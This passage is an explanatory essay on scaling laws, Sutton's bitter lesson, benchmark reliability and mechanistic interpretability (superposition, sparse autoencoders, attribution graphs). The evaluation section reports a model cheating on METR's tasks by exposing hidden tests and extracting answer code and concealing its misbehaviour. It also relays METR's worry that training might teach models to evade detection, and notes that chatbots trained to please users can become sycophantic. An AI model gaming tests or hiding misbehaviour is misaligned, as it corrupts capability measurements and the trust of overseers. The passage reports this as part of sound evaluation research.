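With these constants, Chinchilla is almost exactly balanced, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted losses become 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap shrinks to 0.026, less than half the earlier figure.

The same mistake made the published constants look far too certain. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the plot and got an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The main finding, that parameters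 and text should grow together, held up in both re-examinations.

The correction matters more to theorists than to engineers. DeepMind had based Chinchilla's size on all three methods, so it was a good model whichever set of constants is used. But theorists had treated the published exponents as facts to explain, and the correction raised one of them from 0.28 to 0.37.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

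The constants do not carry over between datasets either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a law for C4, a collection of web text, on the assumption that the two exponents were equal. It got 0.353 for both, with new values for the other constants. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but does worse when fitted only to the runs that used less computing power and used to predict the rest. The predictions get worse as the gap in computing power grows. This is a serious weakness, because the main reason to have a loss formula is to predict large runs from small ones.

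### What a predicted loss leaves open

Even if a developer could predict the loss perfectly, it would still be hard to know what the model will be able to do. One of Hoffmann's tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and improved on 51 subjects. It got worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the scaling law can't be used to predict which four. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

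Other behaviour changed by very different amounts:

- On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% against Gopher's 29.5%. Hoffmann's team contrasted this with an earlier study and suggested that modelling the training text better can improve truthfulness by itself.
- At working out whom a pronoun refers to, Chinchilla improved by 3.2 percentage points for male pronouns and by 8.3 for female ones.
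- The toxicity of its text hardly changed. The average score from an automatic classifier was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher.

The loss is an average over all tokens, so if an ability matters for only one token in a million, a model could gain or lose it completely without visibly changing the loss.

The law also applies only to text like the training text. A model can score well on familiar inputs and still do badly on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers were much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than one on a beach, because they had learned to rely partly on the background. If most of the cows in a test set also stand on grass, a classifier can get an excellent score this way. Researchers can even alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier confidently gives the wrong label.

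Researchers also don't know why the exponents have the values they do. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the form of their equation with existing mathematical results. For networks with two layers, the model term should shrink as 1/√N, and known limits on gradient methods suggest that the data term can shrink no faster than 1/√D. Both exponents would be about ½ at best, but the measured ones are clearly lower. Halving the data term would take four times as much text with an exponent of ½, about 6.5 times as much with the corrected 0.37, and almost twelve times as much with the originally published 0.28.

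*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible explanations for the exponents in scaling laws, including the geometry of the data and the separate features that a network learns, but none reliably predicts the exponents in realistic cases. The paper also notes that a scaling law holds within one family of architectures. Developers mostly find out whether a new design has better constants by training it.

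Simon's group is hopeful about the unexplained regularities in neural networks, because Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began without an explanation. But researchers can't tell from a fitted loss curve where it will stop working, and the same is true of the gas laws.

### The bitter lesson

The strongest argument that AI can do without such explanations comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton thinks that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten all others by a large margin. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which always helps at first and is satisfying. Later the approach stops improving and even hinders further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which applies far more computation to search or learning.

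His examples are well chosen:

- In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- Go went the same way twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that knew much less and computed much more.
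- Computer vision researchers used to design detectors for edges and other shapes by hand, and have since replaced them with networks that learn their own.

He says the pattern arises because computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over one research project, the available computation looks roughly constant, so adding human knowledge seems to be the way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computation becomes available, and the hand-built parts make a program less able to use it.

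Events since 2019 have mostly supported this view. Nguyen observes that scaling has reduced the need for explanation, because a method that scales well often keeps improving with more data and computation, while the search for a good explanation may produce nothing. A company that only wants better scores therefore has a clear reason to choose a larger training run over work on a theory of neural networks.

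But Sutton's historical evidence concerns what people build into a system. Michael Nielsen, in some rough notes, also reads the essay as being about the temptation to add expert knowledge. Studying a finished network adds nothing to it, and none of Sutton's four examples is about that kind of work. A linguist who examines a trained speech recogniser to find out what grammar it has learned is not making the mistake Sutton describes, as one who programs rules of grammar into it would be.

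Training Chinchilla used about as much computation as training Gopher, but Chinchilla was better because Hoffmann's team knew more about how training works. Knowledge of this kind, about learning itself, fits Sutton's view because it is knowledge about how to use computation well.

Sutton's second lesson is a greater threat to a microscopic theory. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about contents such as space, objects or symmetries. If the contents of a trained network are also like that, an account of its parts might become a catalogue that nobody can summarise. Researchers could then explain any given circuit and still not have a general theory.

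This could be true, but the historical examples don't establish it. They show that people failed to guess in advance what a good system would need to contain. Recognising a pattern in something that already exists is usually much easier than inventing the thing, and researchers can investigate directly whether trained networks contain simple patterns. Sutton's account of vision includes a partial exception, because he grants that modern networks still build in convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image. Convolution is a simple idea about space, and it has scaled very well.

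Sutton wants to build in only the methods that discover and capture complexity, and he never suggests that those methods can't be understood. His argument therefore leaves plenty of room for a theory of how networks learn, but less for a simple theory of what they have learned.

### When the measurements fail

Work without a theory depends heavily on good measurements. For years, fairly simple measurements were enough. On MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, the 2020 model GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Even Chinchilla scored well below the 89.8% that Hoffmann's team gave as the average for human experts.

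By 2026 models could do long pieces of work, and evaluators had begun to measure them by task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time. Task length here is the time a person would need, not the time the system runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

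In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its usual method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, meaning tasks that would take a person more than a full working day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Even five hours, the lower end of METR's range of uncertainty, is remarkable for a system whose makers can't explain how it works.

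The trouble is that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. It did this sort of thing more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the estimate depends enormously on how the evaluators treat those attempts:

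| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral choice. Whether to count those runs as failures or successes depends on the purpose of the measurement. An answer stolen from the test environment is a failure to someone who wants to delegate honest work, but finding the exploit is evidence of skill to someone worried about what a system could do if it ignored the rules. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that the wording of the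 instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the usual method gives a result that depends partly on the prompt.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the trend in a case where a new measurement would be most useful. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

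A much older problem with benchmarks is contamination, in which test material appears in a model's training data. In 2022, Hoffmann's team worried that contamination might explain some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher at predicting standard passages, because Chinchilla had been trained on far more text. The team therefore put more weight on other tests. Nguyen says that developers now train on datasets so large that it is often unclear how much they overlap with a benchmark.

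Nguyen also describes the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that a small change in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. Developers who optimise for a score may also get a high score without the quality it was meant to measure. For example, training chatbots to please users can produce models that agree with users even when the users are wrong.

More careful testing can reduce most of these problems, but METR raises one that would be harder to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol fairly openly showed some undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. It would worry more if a future model displayed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection instead of to behave well. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release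 cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that avoids detection, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Examining the computations inside the model might also distinguish them, but only if researchers can identify the relevant parts and say what they do.

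## Features and circuits as the basic objects of a theory

The obvious way to find out whether a network represents something, such as a dog's head, is to train a *linear probe*. This is a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations in one layer to predict whether an image contains a dog's head. Even if the probe predicts well on new images, the layer may not have a dog-head detector.

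Olah thinks this kind of top-down search, which starts with a guess about the whole and looks for support, easily misleads people. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reliably contain dog-head detectors, and the layer just before the dog-head detector contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. An image with all three nearly always shows a dog's head, so a probe that adds them up will seem to find a dog-head detector one layer too early. The probe's predictions are right, but the probe did the adding up, not that layer. A large network computes so many things that some will correlate with almost any plausible guess, including a false one.

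Intervening on the layer doesn't fully solve this. If a researcher deletes the direction the probe found, the network gets worse at recognising dog heads, because the real detector in the next layer loses its inputs. Reading the weights can establish where the network combines the snout, fur and eyes.

This is why Olah prefers to start small. If a circuit is small enough, its behavior can be worked out mathematically, and anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. But such claims cover very little of what a network does. He hopes that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about whole models down into claims about circuits. Circuits would then be a fallback, like the axioms of mathematics or the machine instructions beneath a computer program. Mathematicians and programmers seldom work at that level, but they can use it to check a claim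 or translate between two abstractions.

The comparison with programs makes it seem easier than it is to translate claims about a model's behavior into claims about its circuits. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions by known rules, so a statement about the source code has a definite translation. Nobody has such rules for translating "this model will never lie" into statements about circuits, and Olah calls his own sketch of how to do it vague and highly speculative.

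In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for working from the bottom up. They grant that a simple tool such as a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about a mechanism once someone has the right one. But they expect that thinking of the hypothesis will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more capable. This is probably the better argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone ever reducing a whole model to its circuits.

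### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, modelled their programme on cell theory. In 1839, Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them survive in modern biology, and the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and his colleagues thought it useful to state strong claims even at that risk, and offered three "speculative" ones about neural networks:

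1. *Features* are the fundamental units of a network. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the *universality* hypothesis.

A "direction" is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which specify a point in a 500-dimensional space. A feature might correspond to 0.8 of one neuron plus 0.6 of another, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

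Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. The network builds them mainly from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The connection between two neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When a crude detector and a full one have similar orientations, the positive weights between them trace out a curve, so the full detector responds when small matching pieces of curve appear at every point along that curve. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the full detector. The pattern of weights rotates with the full detector's orientation.

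Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation in seven ways. They generated images that strongly activate the neurons, examined photographs that do the same, and tested the neurons on artificial curves. They rotated photographs and found that as one detector's response weakened, the response of the detector for the next orientation grew. They worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons use the output to detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, they used their understanding of a curve detector to set all its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. This last test is the most impressive, because a mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. As they acknowledge, the tests can't rule out that a rare second kind of input also activates these neurons.

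Most people would have guessed that a vision network detects curves. The same layers also contain neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. In hindsight, these neurons make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. But almost nobody would have thought to look for them, so a top-down search would probably have missed them.

A later circuit spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for them. It could have looked for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Instead it has two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right:

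- At each stage, detectors in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast.
- Detectors for a head joined to a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side.
- At the end, neurons that take input from both pathways respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The curve circuit and the dog-head circuit are separate parts of the network, and Olah and his colleagues did not trace a continuous path from curves up to dogs' heads. They had not yet tested the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, so their account of it was less well supported than their account of curves.

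A person who understands one curve detector and the rule of rotation understands the whole family. If networks have millions of parts, a theory of those parts will need this kind of simplification. In his 2023 essay, Olah hopes that such families will also organise the features of language models, and mentions neurons that fit the pattern "word X in language Y". If most features belong to families with simple rules, a description of the families could be much shorter than a description of every feature.

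### Superposition

Many neurons don't have a single meaning, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so it is not responding to a subtle quality that cats and cars share.

A network can mix features even when it is able to tell them apart. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish which one a given activation represents.

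Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this really happens in networks small enough to analyse. They invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what a network had to represent. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

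h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*, *b* is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance *I*:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the *m* most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are usually present. But as Elhage's team made features sparser, the network began to represent more features than it had dimensions.

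An example with two features in one dimension shows why. Let W = [1, −1], so the features point in opposite directions. If only the first is present, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU sets the negative number to zero, and the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The second feature is recovered equally well if it is the only one present. If both have the value 0.8, they cancel and the output is (0, 0).

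Suppose that the features are equally important and each is present with probability *p*, which is 1 − S. The expected loss from superposition is then p²/3. The alternative is to keep one feature and always output the average value of the other, which has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. When p is 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with superposition and 0.016 with the alternative, which is about nineteen times as high. When p is 1, superposition has a loss of 0.33, four times the alternative's 0.083. Superposition is better below p = 4/7 and the alternative is better above it, so the better solution changes abruptly at that point. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions like this in trained networks and in their calculations, and compare them to phase changes in physics.

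With five equally important features and two dimensions, the toy network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each feature interferes with another by the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions have length 1, the biases are zero, and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the calculation goes as follows:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before the ReLU | Output |
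|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The larger interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it, but the 0.31 from the two neighbours remains. A negative bias can reduce it. With a bias of −0.45 and directions of length 1.20, for example, the output is exactly right when feature 1 is at full strength, but a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks have a slight negative bias and directions a little longer than 1, which is a compromise between leaving some interference and weakening partly active features.

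The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. With no bias, each comes out as only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, comes out as 0.62. Such mistakes would greatly increase the network's error if they happened often, but they are rare when features are sparse. At the density where Elhage's team found the regular pentagon, each feature is present in 5% of inputs, so about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain two or more.

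In larger toy networks, features also formed opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, but Elhage's team thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a forum post describing about thirty hours of work, supports that view. Its authors changed the loss to count only errors on features that were present, and could then fit dozens of features into two dimensions. They were not confident in their findings, but the change is simple and the result makes sense, because such a loss no longer penalises false alarms. It suggests that superposition is more general than the pentagon.

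Language models probably have far more superposition than vision models. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) pointed out that a single photograph can contain many vertical edges, whereas his name might come up once in a hundred million tokens of text. Text also refers to many more things. Greater superposition fits the observation that clean neurons are much rarer in language models.

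Superposition makes the gas analogy harder to apply. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be noisily simulating a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, the network's natural parts are not the neurons, which can be listed directly, and researchers have to infer those parts before studying how they interact.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

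In the pentagon, a researcher cannot recover the five features from the two numbers in *h* without a further assumption. Feature 1 at strength 1 gives the same point as features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. But if features are usually absent, the explanation with a single feature is much more likely.

A sparse autoencoder applies this assumption to real activations. It has two parts, an encoder that computes the strengths of the features and a decoder that uses them to rebuild the activations:

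f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *f* is a much longer list of feature strengths. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any given input. In the pentagon example, this total is 1 for the correct explanation and 3.24 for the other. Increasing the constant λ makes the descriptions sparser but less accurate. Training uses no labels for the features, so researchers name them afterwards, usually by reading passages on which each one is active.

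In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. A forum post about the paper quotes Anthropic as saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) successfully applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes one feature as a combination of neurons that activates on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to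 a version of the model in which it had strengthened this feature.

Feature names can mislead, because they usually come from the inputs that activate a feature most. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Later work raised more serious doubts about sparse autoencoders, but by then researchers had started building circuits from such features.

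### Tracing one answer through a language model

A dictionary of features is only a parts list. To find out how features affect one another, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place. A transcoder imitates a computation: it takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. With *x* for the input to layer *l*, and *ŷ* for the predicted output of its neurons, the calculation is

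a_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. Training again minimizes reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features.

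Ameisen's team then ran models with the transcoder in place of the original neurons. For a small 18-layer model, the best version gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, but a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is still a different network.

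To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to the substitute that make up the difference between it and the original model. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions in the text, at their values in the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

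Simple multiplication now describes how one feature directly affects another. If an earlier feature has strength 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature's input. These contributions add up to the whole input. An *attribution graph* has features as its nodes and the contributions as its links. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved, which is a serious omission.

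Lindsey's team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, with a transcoder of 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. After grouping related features by hand, they found this sequence in the graph:

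1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the naming features together activate features that favour the answer "Austin".

There was also a direct link from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups of features and their labels, then intervened on the original model to check that it works this way too. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland,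 the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorised a link between two cities, there would be no reason to expect Sacramento. Swapping in something other than an American state sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests the circuit works most readily with states.

In a second case, the model planned a rhyme before writing the line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

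Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the team says that even in those it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, which makes it a very good tool for exploration. But a method that usually fails can't yet support general claims about how a model works, and the prompts it succeeds on may well be unusually simple.

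### Whether different networks have the same parts

The value of studying features and circuits depends partly on the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues asked what biology would look like if every species' cells had completely different organelles. If the strongest form of universality is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If universality is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that developers stop replacing them every year.

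They called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high–low frequency detectors in several vision networks of different designs, including some trained on pictures of scenes instead of ImageNet's objects. Better evidence would be hard to get. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs, so finding highly correlated neurons in two networks isn't enough to show that they detect the same feature. Ideally, researchers would match features across several layers of two networks and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in both.

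Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites research that found the same neurons in separate training runs of GPT-2, an early language model. It also cites work showing that multilingual models reuse circuits for grammar that languages share and have separate components for whatever is specific to one language. Lindsey's team also found language-independent features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and more of them than in a smaller model. But repeated runs of one design are an easy case, and circuits shared between languages inside one model are weak evidence that two models share circuits.

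In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the evidence for this convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

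The comparison used 1,024 images with accompanying text. A vision model turns each image into a point in its activation space, and a language model does the same with the text, giving two clouds of 1,024 points to compare. *Global* measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall pattern of similarities between points in each cloud. A *local* measure finds each point's ten nearest neighbours in both clouds and counts how many are the same.

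The global measures have a bias that grows with the size of the model. For two completely unrelated clouds, in standardised units, the expected value of the total squared covariance that CKA draws on is

d₁d₂/(n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions and *n* is the number of points. Wider models therefore look more alike by chance. The expected overlap between two lists of *k* neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1% here, regardless of width. Depth adds a second bias. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

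Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that the images no longer went with their own text. They repeated the whole calculation on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above the level that chance rarely exceeds. For 204 pairs of models, they then checked how closely similarity tracked the ability of the language model:

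| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

As models improve, their representations increasingly match in which items are close to which, but not in how far apart the items are, even among near neighbours. Gröger's group calls this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is still an open question why this happens. A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), accepts the finding but says that the contrast between strong local agreement and weak global similarity still needs interpretation.

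The corrected results are mildly bad news for a theory of parts. If two networks had the same features, with the same angles between them and the same strengths, all the distances between their representations would match. The results count against that version of universality, at least between vision and language models, which is the most demanding comparison. Networks could still share many features but arrange them differently. The results don't establish this either, because two networks could put the same photographs close together for different reasons.

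### What researchers agree on

Researchers share the word "feature" for the basic object but don't agree on its definition. Olah said in his talk that he had no very compelling definition. He had in mind something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, and he didn't want to define it as a property that people can understand, because a network might use concepts that people lack. Elhage's team considered three definitions and mostly worked with the idea that a feature is whatever would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This definition works well in theory, but it refers to a network that nobody has trained, so it can't settle a disagreement about an existing one.

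Both defended the vagueness by citing Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how mathematicians improve their definitions by arguing over cases. That is reasonable. Early researchers of electricity also worked without knowing what it was, but they could agree on whether a particular jar was charged. Neural network researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a dictionary contains the right features, except in toy models where they put the features in themselves. The programme therefore has only a promising candidate for the agreed objects that Kuhn's first test requires.

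Work on features and circuits does considerably better on model solutions, which Kuhn thought held a science together when researchers imitated them. The tests for curve detectors also worked, with small changes, for the high–low frequency detectors. Other people have made variations of the toy model of superposition. Sparse autoencoders led to transcoders. Someone who has followed the Dallas example knows how to begin on a prompt about Oakland.

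The weak point is reliability. In normal science, a researcher can assume a puzzle has a solution. But when an attribution graph gives no insight, it is hard to know whether the researcher missed something, the transcoder found the wrong features, or the network has no simple mechanism for that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues still called interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field" in 2025 and expected something better to replace their transcoders.

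Some of the results should hold even if the tools used to find them are replaced. Scientists studying electricity still had to explain the Leyden jar long after they had changed their minds about the electrical fluid. Similarly, any later theory of the parts of a language model will have to explain why an intervention can make the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt.

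## Problems with features, and decomposing the weights instead

When sparse autoencoders learn bigger dictionaries of features, common features can split into smaller ones. This shouldn't happen if features are a network's fundamental units and each one is a direction, as *Zoom In* proposed. A big enough dictionary would then keep its common features as it grew, and add at most some rare ones. Lee Sharkey lists several such anomalies in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, and he now thinks many of them arise because "feature" has no satisfactory definition.

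### Anomalies in the dictionaries

Some features need more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models place the days of the week around a circle. A model could then find the day four days after Friday by moving four steps around the circle. A position on the circle takes two numbers, and a researcher who looks at only one of them can't tell which day it is. It is also hard in general to tell where one such feature ends and another begins. If a model had one circle for days and another for months, researchers would need a principle for counting them as two two-dimensional features rather than one four-dimensional feature.

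A sparse autoencoder could describe the circle with seven directions, one for each day. The angles between the directions would encode the order of the days, but the theory of features doesn't explain those angles. In the toy models of superposition, features spread out to limit interference, which gives no reason for Tuesday to lie next to Monday. Jake Mendel wrote about this problem in 2024.

Another problem is feature splitting, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described in *Towards Monosemanticity*. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature splits into narrower ones. A direction for French text, for example, might be replaced by separate directions for French recipes and French contracts. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one element for every training example, so it would list the data instead of explaining the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq,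 Braun and colleagues (2026) measured this splitting in transcoders trained on a small language model. When they enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 elements to 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all the extra elements, and a geometric check indicated that these mostly split old features instead of representing new ones.

In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues identified a related problem they called absorption. Suppose one direction stands for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". The dictionary can describe "short" by using both directions at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But it can also replace the second direction with the diagonal between the two, and use that alone at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty on total strength is lower for the diagonal. The "starts with S" feature then stays at zero on "short",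 even though the word starts with S, so the feature's name is misleading.

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found in 2025 that small dictionaries miss some features, while the elements of larger ones can be broken down further. For example, an element for Einstein might be a sum of directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". So there may be no dictionary size at which the elements are the basic ones.

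The same penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is *s*, the autoencoder outputs the strength *f* that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is f = s − λ/2. With a true strength of 1 and λ = 0.2, *f* is 0.9. Researchers have found several ways to partly correct this "shrinkage".

Finally, a network can spread one computation over several layers, or over several attention heads within a layer. Cross-layer transcoders handle some of the computations spread over layers, and other researchers have proposed separate methods for attention. Sharkey objects that these fixes don't fit together, and that each leaves the other anomalies unresolved.

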